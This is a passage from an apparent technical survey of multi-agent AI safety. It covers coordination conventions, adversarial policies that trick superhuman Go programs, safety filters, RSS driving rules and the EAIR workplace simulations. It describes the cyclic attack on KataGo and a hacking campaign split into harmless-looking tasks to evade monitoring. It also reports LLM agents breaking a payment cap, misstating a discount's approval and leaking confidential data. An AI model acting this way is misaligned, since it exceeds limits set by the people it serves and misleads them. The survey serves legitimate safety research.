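Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% of games to about 5%, and it turned the light on in all the others. Newer models don't reliably do better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

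Shared background can even create a new conflict. In a version of the lever game, one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. When asked to write a program that plays the game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would work if everyone followed it.

Hayler and colleagues added a short set of principles to the prompt, telling the models to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in tasks where the agents had time to establish a convention as they played, they kept choosing the safe option instead. The remedy still requires some prior coordination, because developers must agree on a common text,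 but this is much less demanding than training their agents together.

### Training with varied partners

Population training exposes an agent to many partners before deployment. In a common version, fictitious co-play, the designer first trains several self-play agents from different random seeds and saves frozen copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from these copies, which include beginners as well as experts.

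Training with a pool of partners doesn't solve the lever game. Every fully trained agent in the pool favours one of the nine levers worth 1, so the new agent learns to pick whichever lever is most common in its pool. The odd lever earns nothing with these partners. The most common lever will probably be different in another developer's pool, so new agents trained with the two pools again match about one time in nine. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi, and these agents also did poorly with agents from separate runs.

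Varied partners are more useful when an agent has time to work out whom it is playing with. Zhang and colleagues used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soups. Their pool of partners contained six agents, each saved at three stages, and both the pool and the new agent trained on many randomly generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which pushed the network to keep track of its partner because that state depends on the partner's actions. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar partners.

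In a trial with 73 people on two kitchen layouts, Zhang and colleagues' agent achieved a significantly higher average score than five alternatives, and participants rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained on either layout, whereas four of the alternatives had trained on exactly those two. The team could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimates loosely matched how much experience participants reported. The agent's weights stayed fixed during play, so it adapted in context. Each game lasted only 200 steps, and mistakes had no consequence beyond lost points.

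A more varied pool isn't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each pool acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means identically. Their own pool scored 0.30 and the pool of a competing method, CoMeDi, scored 0.43, yet CoMeDi's agent did worse with people. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise conclude that increasing partner diversity often fails to produce reliable results with unseen partners. They instead block off parts of the state space during training, which forces agents to deal with situations and partner behaviour they would otherwise rarely encounter.

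### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In theory, unfamiliar opponents are less of a problem than unfamiliar partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. For example, a player who shows heads at random half the time in matching pennies breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. Self-play in games like Go is meant to find such a policy, but a trained network only approximates it.

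How much a policy's remaining errors matter depends on the opponent. Let V(π, μ) be the average result of policy π against opponent μ. The worst average result that a test against a fixed set M of opponents can measure is the minimum of V(π, μ) over M. An opponent that searches for weaknesses pushes the result towards the minimum over all possible μ, which can be much lower. In matching pennies, suppose player A wins one point when the coins match, loses one when they differ, and shows heads 60% of the time. Against opponents who choose heads or tails with equal probability, A breaks even on average, however long the test lasts. An opponent who notices the bias shows tails every time, and A loses an average of 0.2 points per round.

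Rare weaknesses are even easier to miss. If ordinary opponents stumble on a fatal weakness once in a million games, a test of 10,000 games has a 99% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knows about it can use it in every game.

A policy may also fit its training opponent too closely. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that trained only against one fixed opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1. The same agent lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent trained by self-play.

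A system trained by self-play can still lose to opponents it did not meet in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The attacker won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, mostly with a cyclic attack, rather than by playing good Go. In this attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. An attacker can therefore practise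 on a similar program, so keeping a program's weights secret is only a partial defence.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained the program on hand-made positions containing the attack, trained attackers and defenders against each other over many rounds, and changed the network's architecture. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic attack.

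Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since the rules are fixed, the programs are extremely strong on average, and they already train against an opponent that is trying to win. The tests date from 2024 and don't establish how well the Go programs of 2026 would resist attack. But newer defences should also be tested against attackers trained after the defence is complete. Testing against only the known attacks would have made some of the failed defences look successful.

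### Self-play driving at very large scale

The best evidence that self-play can prepare a policy for road users it did not meet in training comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in the Gigaflow simulator without human driving data. One policy network controlled every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

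The traffic was more varied than in ordinary self-play. Each road user had its own size and randomly drawn reward weights, such as those for avoiding collisions or obeying red lights. The policy received the weights of the road user it was controlling but not those of the others. The single network in effect supplied a whole population of partners, in which some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic.

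The team then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team reviewed each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to problems with the benchmark, such as scenarios that began with two road users already overlapping. The policy beat all the earlier methods, which is impressive because most of them had been designed for or trained on a particular benchmark.

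The other cars in these tests were simulated, although the abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". nuPlan and Waymax took their maps and starting positions from recordings of real traffic, and Waymax also took the cars' paths from them. A rule-based formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, set the other cars' speeds, mainly from the gap to the car ahead. The scenarios lasted between 8 and 14 seconds. CARLA's traffic also follows hand-written rules. The policy therefore coped with several kinds of driver it had never met, but these were fixed and fairly simple, and none learned from its behaviour.

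The policy did not drive a physical car, and it received the positions and speeds of nearby road users instead of raw camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since addressed the lack of image input by training on simulated images, though still in a simulator.

It is also unclear how much of the benchmark performance depends on self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared policies trained by self-play with one trained as the only learner among recorded and rule-based traffic. On six simulated evaluations, the best self-play policy performed about as well as the single learner, with no consistent advantage.

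*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, shows how self-play can produce safe driving with the wrong conventions. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. Copies of the policy controlled both cars, and they never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one test. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and could run into a car that had learned to expect the opposite. This policy had no reward for obeying give-way lines, while Gigaflow's reward included a penalty for violations at stop lines, so the result doesn't show that Gigaflow has the same fault.

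Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to correct such conventions. They trained a small model to imitate recorded drivers, then trained a policy by self-play with a penalty for actions that were unlikely under the imitation model. They tested each policy among replayed recordings of human traffic.

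| Result in replayed human traffic | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Human data made the policy much less likely to cause a collision, but it left the road more often. Its overall success rate hardly changed, though it rose to 97.3% with three hours of data. Policies trained with human data also drove at closer to human speeds and kept larger gaps. Replayed cars don't react, so some collisions are unavoidable, and the test can't show whether real drivers would find the policy easier to deal with.

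One comparison in this study shows the same pattern as the air hockey example. Policies trained against the replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of those scenarios, fewer than any of the self-play policies. But when copies of these policies drove among each other, the collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2%, compared with 0.2% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data.

None of these driving tests includes a road user that searches for the policy's weaknesses. People can find such weaknesses without a computer. As a mild example, pedestrians may discover that an automated car always brakes for them. A driver who wants to cut in could likewise learn which manoeuvres make the car give way.

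## Safety limits that depend on what others do

A car that never brakes for drivers who cut in will crash, but if it brakes for all of them, they can easily exploit it. Designers usually handle this by adding a penalty for collisions to the reward, but a policy may still risk a collision if the expected gain is large enough. Many operators would rather set a limit that the policy must not exceed. However, a policy that stays within the limit with some partners may exceed it with others.

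### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov game adds costs and limits to an ordinary Markov game. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives each agent i one or more cost functions Cᵢ, each with a limit bᵢ. The agents share a reward R and look for policies that maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ)] ≤ bᵢ for every agent i

The cost here depends on the state and the agent's own action. At the doorway, these don't determine whether "go" ends in a collision. A designer can apply the cost one step later, when the state includes the collision, or make it depend on the joint action, as *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does. Either way, the expected cost depends on every agent's policy.

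Discounting also needs care, because at γ = 0.9 a collision 50 steps ahead counts for only 0.5% as much as an immediate one. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) therefore uses a separate discount factor for costs, which a designer can set closer to 1.

The usual way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price that changes during training. With U(π) for the expected return and C(π) for the expected cost, the learner maximises

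U(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose a doorway robot gets a reward of 1 for each passage and no penalty for collisions, but may collide in at most 1% of meetings. Its partner goes 5% of the time. If the robot goes with probability p, it gets through in 0.95p of meetings and collides in 0.05p, so it maximises 0.95p − λ(0.05p − 0.01), where the weight λ rises when collisions exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. When λ is below 19, the best policy is to go every time, which causes collisions in 5% of meetings and pushes λ up. When λ is above 19, the best policy is to wait every time, which brings λ back down. A learner that adapts fully to each new value of λ keeps switching between the two policies. It goes 20% of the time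 on average, which meets the limit exactly, but at any moment it either collides at five times the permitted rate or never moves.

An engineer could instead fix p at 20%. The robot then stays within its limit until the partner starts going 20% of the time. At that point the collision rate rises from 1% to 4%, even though the robot's policy has not changed.

A limit on average cost also allows rare disasters. If a scratched bumper counts as a cost of 1 and a death as a cost of 1,000, then one scratched bumper per thousand runs and one death per million runs both average 0.001 per run.

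Setting the limit to zero would rule out both, but the Lagrangian method handles a zero limit badly, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The total violation can't be negative, so λ rises after every violation and never falls. A large λ makes policy updates large and training unstable. In the doorway example, λ eventually passes 19 and the robot waits forever. Similarly, in one of the paper's simulations, agents trained with a heavy safety penalty ignored their goals entirely.

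Their own method, Def-MARL, sets a limit z on the task cost instead of using a multiplier that can grow without bound. The policy learns to reduce whichever is larger, the worst safety violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. During operation, each robot picks the smallest z for which its network predicts no safety violation.

### Safety during learning and afterwards

A limit on the finished policy does not restrict the agent while it is learning, so a robot that learns on a factory floor needs a limit for that period as well. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm whose total violation during learning grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the length of training. The average violation falls toward zero as training continues, but the total can keep growing, and its upper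 bound is ten times higher when training lasts a hundred times as long.

A policy trained without a single collision can still be dangerous, which is a known risk with safety filters.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before the machine carries it out. The filter works out from the current state which actions are allowed. If the proposed action is among them, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest allowed action, usually the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposal. The guards on Interstate 24 also corrected the policy's choices, but they used hand-written traffic rules.

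Many filters for robots define "allowed" with a control barrier function, which Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, describe as preventing a system from approaching its limits faster than a permitted rate. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. In the simplest version, an action is allowed if

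dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

For example, let h be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, with α = 1 per second. The robot may approach at 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, so it never hits the wall. With α = 2, it could approach at 4 m/s from 2 m away, but if it can brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 4 m to stop. A usable h must therefore account for speed and braking power. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) describes finding such an h as difficult for complex machines and large teams.

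In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of agents with a safety filter and then tested them without it. The filter kept training free of collisions, but after they removed it, a policy trained with the standard algorithm SAC collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had converted unsafe actions the policy proposed into safe ones, so proposing them never had bad results and the critic overvalued them.

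Their remedy trains the policy on the actions the robots actually carried out, rather than the ones it proposed. It also trains the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial states where a collision is close, because the filtered training runs rarely reach such states. In the same setting, the resulting policy ran without a filter for 300 episodes and had no collisions. With 16 robots instead of the three used in training, it collided in 7% of episodes, while a version trained without the artificial states collided in every episode.

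### Two robots head-on

Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor at 2 m/s each, and each can brake at 2 m/s². Each robot needs v²/2a = 1 m to stop, but the gap it needs to avoid a collision also depends on what the other does.

| The other robot | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes at once | 2 m |
| Brakes half a second late | 3 m |
| Brakes at once, but only at 1 m/s² | 3 m |
| Never brakes | No distance is enough |

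In the second row, the other robot covers an extra metre before it starts to brake. In the last row, the first robot stops after a second and the other drives into it. If they start 10 m apart, they collide after 4.5 seconds. The first robot can avoid the collision only by reversing or moving aside.

A designer could build a filter on the first row, with h equal to the gap minus both stopping distances. The robots provably never touch if both brake by the time h reaches zero. If one brakes half a second late from a gap of 2 m, they collide at a combined speed of about 2.6 m/s, even though the other did nothing wrong. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires both robots to brake in time.

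### Dividing the duty to avoid a collision

In the corridor, both robots were supposed to brake equally, but the braking could be divided in other ways, and someone has to choose one. For simplicity, suppose the robots can change speed instantly, and let v_A and v_B be their speeds toward each other. The barrier condition is then v_A + v_B ≤ αh. With α = 1 and h = 2 m, the two speeds can total at most 2 m/s, but the condition doesn't determine each robot's share.

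A central program can settle this by correcting all the robots' actions together. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt begin with this centralized approach in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes such a filter in the remote-access laboratory where Jain and colleagues ran their trials. The filter changes users' commands only when a collision is imminent, and it let ten robots swap positions. The central program needs one constraint for each pair of robots, so three robots require 3 constraints and twenty require 190. Gadipudi and colleagues found that the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, the latter being a third of the time available for each step. The program also needs every robot's state and proposed action, which competing companies are unlikely to share.

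Without a central program, each robot can limit its own approach speed to half the allowed total, αh/2, which is 1 m/s in this example. It can check this limit with its own sensors. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that two robots cannot collide if both keep to their limits, and their proof allows for small violations. But if robot A approaches at 1 m/s and robot B at 2 m/s, the total is 3 m/s and the condition fails, even though A kept to its limit.

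Splitting the duty equally suits robots that are equally agile. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives more of the duty to robots that can manoeuvre easily, but never more than a robot can physically deliver. Remy and colleagues weight each agent's deviation from its preferred action by a number γᵢ, and the filter minimises the weighted sum of squared deviations. If two robots must reduce their combined speed by 1.2 m/s and their weights are 1 and 2, the first slows down by 0.8 m/s and the second by 0.4 m/s. They estimate such weights from recordings of human drivers, using a range of possible weights for each situation because people in similar situations don't all behave alike.

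If each robot's safety filter is designed for the case where the other robot does nothing, each robot makes the full correction itself. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* that this makes the group overcautious. They add a coordination step that assigns safety constraints to the robots, so that each robot enforces only its own. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) assigns them through an auction among the robots and tests this method in numerical simulations.

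Every scheme needs both robots to use compatible shares of the necessary slowing down. As at the doorway, two conventions can each be sensible but incompatible. If one maker's robots do half of the slowing down and another's do a third, the remaining sixth never happens.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers rely on assumptions about each other, mostly without stating them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wrote such assumptions down as formulas. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They argue that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid being surrounded is to stay off the road. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, not that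 it is never in one.

The simplest rule covers two cars in one lane, a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a_acc. After that it brakes at a_min or harder. The front car brakes at a_max at most. The smallest safe gap is then

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond properly, which means braking at a_min or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than a_max or drives backwards. If everyone follows the rules and the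 assumptions hold, there are no accidents at all.

The smallest safe gap depends heavily on a_max. The table shows this for two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a_acc = 2 m/s² and a_min = 4 m/s². The last column assumes that all cars are 5 m long and drive at the smallest safe gap.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
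| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | About 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | About 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | About 1,080 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | About 830 |

If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the cars ahead can brake, it has to treat each of them as already stationary. Assuming a limit of 6 m/s² lets the road carry over 60% more traffic, but the safety proof fails if a front car with good brakes decelerates faster than that.

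For cars driving towards each other, RSS allows each car a response time and then requires it to brake. The two robots in the corridor would need 4 m between them if each had half a second to respond, and 5.4 m if each might also accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time.

RSS deals with each of a car's neighbours in traffic separately. It sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each neighbour, and the car obeys the lowest limit. This works because proper responses never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it could receive contradictory instructions when the car in front braked.

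*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS model, states explicitly that a proper response is meant to avoid collisions only when others' behaviour stays within a prescribed range. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that delays can also leave two cars with different assessments of when a situation became dangerous, and so of who should have responded. Blame also depends on the standard chosen. To attribute fault in simulated crashes, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces the tested car's response with that of a reference driver. It uses three reference models, including RSS, to check that the verdict doesn't depend on a single definition of careful driving.

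### Tests with real drones

Three recent methods for learning safe behaviour in teams have been through trials with Crazyflies, quadcopters small enough to sit on a hand.

GCBF+ learns a policy together with a graph control barrier function. For each agent, the function uses only the neighbours within sensing range, however many there are, so the same function works for teams of any size. Zhang and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if the function meets the barrier condition for every agent. They trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and tested it in simulation with up to 1,024.

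| Method and task | Drones | Flights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+, swapping positions | 6 | 32 | No collisions |
| GCBF+, swapping positions around obstacles | 6 | 8 | All succeeded |
| Def-MARL, passing through a narrow corridor | 3 | 16 | All succeeded |
| Def-MARL, the same corridor | 7 | 9 | All succeeded |
| Def-MARL, keeping a moving target in view | 2 | 16 | No safety violations |
| Gadipudi and colleagues, crossing among obstacles without a filter | 3 or 5 | 18 | 17 without contact |

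These are good results, but no collisions in 32 flights is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9%. Def-MARL's target is zero violations, but in simulation, where Zhang and colleagues could test more cases, it kept between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents safe in six tasks with three agents.

The Def-MARL trials also show the effect of a wrong assumption about other drones. In a comparison method, each drone planned its path assuming the others would keep their current velocity, but they were planning too and often changed course. The method succeeded in 62.5% of the corridor flights and stayed safe in 43.75% of the target-watching flights. A failure meant that a drone entered another's safety zone, which was larger than the drone itself, not that the drones touched.

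In the flight with contact, two of Gadipudi and colleagues' drones met in a narrow opening, and the policy steered them into each other. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the fault was in the policy.

In each trial, one laboratory ran all the learning drones, using policies that had been trained together. In the GCBF+ and filter-free trials, an external system supplied the drones' positions and a laptop computed their actions. Zhang and colleagues did include one obstacle in the GCBF+ trials that was controlled by a person instead of a policy. The person moved it at up to the drones' top speed, and the drones avoided it.

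### What errors, delays and outsiders do to the proofs

Robots need extra distance between them to allow for sensing errors. If each robot in the corridor misjudges its own position by up to 10 cm, they need another 20 cm between them. If the other robot is moving at 2.2 m/s instead of the measured 2 m/s, it needs 21 cm more to stop. If the sensors miss a robot, no safety constraint accounts for it. For the speed-controlled robots in their theory, Gadipudi and colleagues show that a sensing radius of 2.5 m is just enough for anything outside it to be harmless. By their formula, a radius 5% shorter would be too short.

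Delays have a similar effect. At 2 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay before one robot brakes adds 20 cm to the distance needed. In the RSS example with a front car that brakes at up to 8 m/s², raising the response time from 1 second to 1.1 adds 3.3 m to the gap. Delays matter for driving software that runs on remote computers, which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines. Even without a network, a computer that acts 20 times a second can't respond between steps. For robots that control their acceleration, as the drones did, Gadipudi and colleagues found that a sideways approach designed to exploit this used 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm safety margin. They therefore rely on measurements, not their theorem, for the drones' safety.

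Engineers can often cover bounded errors and delays with a larger margin. An agent that doesn't cooperate is harder to deal with, because its behaviour is part of the condition itself. For a team, the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = Σⱼ (∂h/∂xⱼ) · (dxⱼ/dt)

where xⱼ is the state of robot j. The sum includes the neighbours' motion as well as the robot's own. A GCBF+ drone doesn't know what its neighbours are about to do, so the condition holds only if they follow the same policy as in training. A neighbour with different software breaks this premise, and so does one of the team's own drones after an update that the others haven't received.

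The proofs for GCBF+ and Def-MARL also hold only if the networks have learned their functions correctly. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally for GCBF+, and Def-MARL's guarantee does not hold if training is inexact. Def-MARL's framework also omits noise, disturbances and communication delays.

### Worst cases and reasonable behaviour

A designer could assume that other agents may do anything their motors allow. Under that assumption, the other robot in the corridor might never brake, so a robot that can't move aside or reverse has to stay out. At the doorway, it would wait every time. In the GCBF+ simulations, a hand-written filter with a cautious setting was about as safe as the learned controller, but far fewer robots reached their goals. One of the methods Gadipudi and colleagues compared penalised robots for approaching any constraint. With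 three robots and four obstacles, the robots reached at most 13% of their goals, even with the filter still on, because every route through the crossing passed close to a constraint.

Learned controllers can get stuck too, because robots can block each other without colliding. As the GCBF+ simulations became more crowded, fewer agents reached their goals. A competing method without a barrier function still got nearly all agents to their goals, but with many more collisions. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as its controller, but leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because of known deadlocks.

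Some researchers expect more from training than from added constraints. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones by self-play against a varied pool of opponents. The drones beat a champion-level human pilot at over 22 m/s and collided half as often as drones trained with the best single-agent methods. This shows that training against other agents can make a policy both faster and safer. But the training lowered the collision rate without setting a limit on it, and a collision between racing drones does much less harm than one between cars.

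Machines that assume others will behave reasonably can keep moving, but their risk depends on how often others don't. Suppose one robot in a thousand brakes more than half a second late, and a fleet that relies on the 3 m rule makes 200 emergency stops a day at exactly that distance. The fleet would have a collision about every five days. A distance of 4 m would allow for a full second of delay and prevent most of these collisions, but the robots would need more room. The one-in-a-thousand rate can also change whenever another company updates its software, so an operator has to keep measuring it.

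Under RSS, when an assumption fails, a car that can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, whoever is to blame. In the corridor, a robot must move aside once the other has clearly failed to brake, which is possible only if there is room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to set the braking and response values, so that every road user can rely on the same ones. Such regulation would work much like the traffic light at the doorway. It could bind carmakers, but a car with worn brakes might still stop more slowly than the set values assume.

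## Why individually safe agents can form an unsafe system

A company has three customer-service agents. Each may grant a customer up to 40 in credit, and the company's cap is 100 per customer. A customer who contacts all three can receive 120, although no agent has exceeded its own limit.

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever each member has it alone. If P(πᵢ) means that agent i is safe by itself and P(π₁, …, πₙ) means that the group is safe, the property composes when, for all policies,

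P(π₁) and … and P(πₙ) together imply P(π₁, …, πₙ)

Some properties do hold for a group whenever they hold for each agent. If files disappear only when an agent issues a delete command, and no agent ever issues one, the group never deletes a file. Individual spending limits keep the group within a cap only if they add up to no more than that cap. Similarly, two robots moving toward each other stay within the permitted approach speed if each keeps to half of it. The company could lower each agent's limit to 33, but each agent would then have to refuse a customer who is owed 40, and a fourth agent with the same limit would raise the possible total to 132.

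Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that many safety properties can hold for each agent and still fail for the group, and that a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. For example, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless one at a time, so monitoring that checked each task separately missed the campaign.

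### A shared cap in a simulated company

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated workplaces to test for failures like the one with the credit limits. In one of them, a language model plays a customer who contacts five agents in turn within a quarter and asks each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent is also a language model, has its own job, such as billing or customer retention, and can pay up to $20 without approval. The employee handbook limits payments to $40 per customer per quarter, but the payment software doesn't enforce that limit.

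The team ran this workplace 60 times, using ten different models. In 47 runs, the agents broke the cap through payments that each stayed within the $20 limit. Missing information explains only part of this, because in 69% of the runs that went over the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total. In one run, the payments had reached exactly $40 when the billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total of $50 and paid another $15.

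The agents also had incentives to pay without checking the payment history. Looking it up took six simulated minutes, when the target for a whole ticket was six to ten, and a large enough payment raised the customer-satisfaction score. Stronger pressure to meet targets raised violations from 21 in 30 runs to 26 in 30.

The other workplaces tested different company rules.

| Task | What went wrong | How often |
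|---|---|---|
| Compensating a customer | Payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 runs |
| Explaining an outage | A reviewer repeated a vice president's false claim that a supplier was to blame | 24 of 120 runs |
| Offering a discount | The email to the customer misstated the discount's approval status | 38 of 150 runs |
| Answering an employee's question | Confidential information reached an employee who had no right to it | 70 of 90 runs |
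| Reviewing a contract | The contract went to a reviewer without access to the relevant company policies | 149 of 240 runs |

Only 2 of 120 reviewers repeated the false claim about the outage when an intern made it. When the claim came from the vice president, who had power over the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, reviewers opened fewer of the records that would have disproved it.

In the discount task, a finance manager said informally that a discount seemed reasonable, but the committee with the authority to approve it had not considered the request. The information passed through several agents. Ninety-four percent of the first summaries dropped the manager's hedging. Later records often upgraded the discount's status, and some final emails told the customer that it was approved. Other agents caught the error in 60 of the 96 runs in which it arose.

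Ma and colleagues count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the log shows where the agents' work interacted and how that contributed to the violation. If one agent paid $50 by itself, that would be an ordinary violation. The agents can complete the task even when an interaction failure occurs, since a customer who receives $65 may well be satisfied. A test that checks only for task completion would miss the failure.

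No model was safest on all five tasks. GPT-5.5 broke the cap in all six of its runs but sent only 5 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in only one of nine runs but sent 21 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer. The samples are small, but they give a company little reason to expect switching models to solve the problem.

The team then tested repairs. One agent examined the logs to find the cause of a failure, another changed the software and a third reviewed the change. For the compensation task, the repaired payment step adds each new payment to the customer's total for the quarter and refuses any that would push the total over the cap. Checking and paying need to be a single step because if two agents both looked up a total of $30 and then each paid $10, the customer would end up with $50.

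The original failure occurred in three of 100 new runs, 20 for each repaired task, and all three were in the discount task. This is a good result, but comparing it with the earlier failure rates would overstate the improvement, because all the retests used GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had broken the cap in only two of its six original runs and was not among the ten models in the main tests of the other four tasks. In the contract retest, the system correctly referred all 20 contracts to a person, but every contract had a defect, so the retest doesn't show whether the repaired system would still approve a good one.

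The repaired systems also had other faults. Another audit of the 100 runs produced 30 more findings, and the team judged 28 of them to be real problems. In the compensation task, for example, the finance agent rejected a request, but another agent then paid it under its own $20 limit. The total stayed below the cap, but the finance agent's refusal had no effect.

### Agents that would each wait for approval

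An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model, the off-switch game, to explain why an agent might allow this. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows u, but the agent doesn't.

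Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to u being 3 and a 40% probability to u being −2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average. If the person approves only good actions, waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent prefers to wait.

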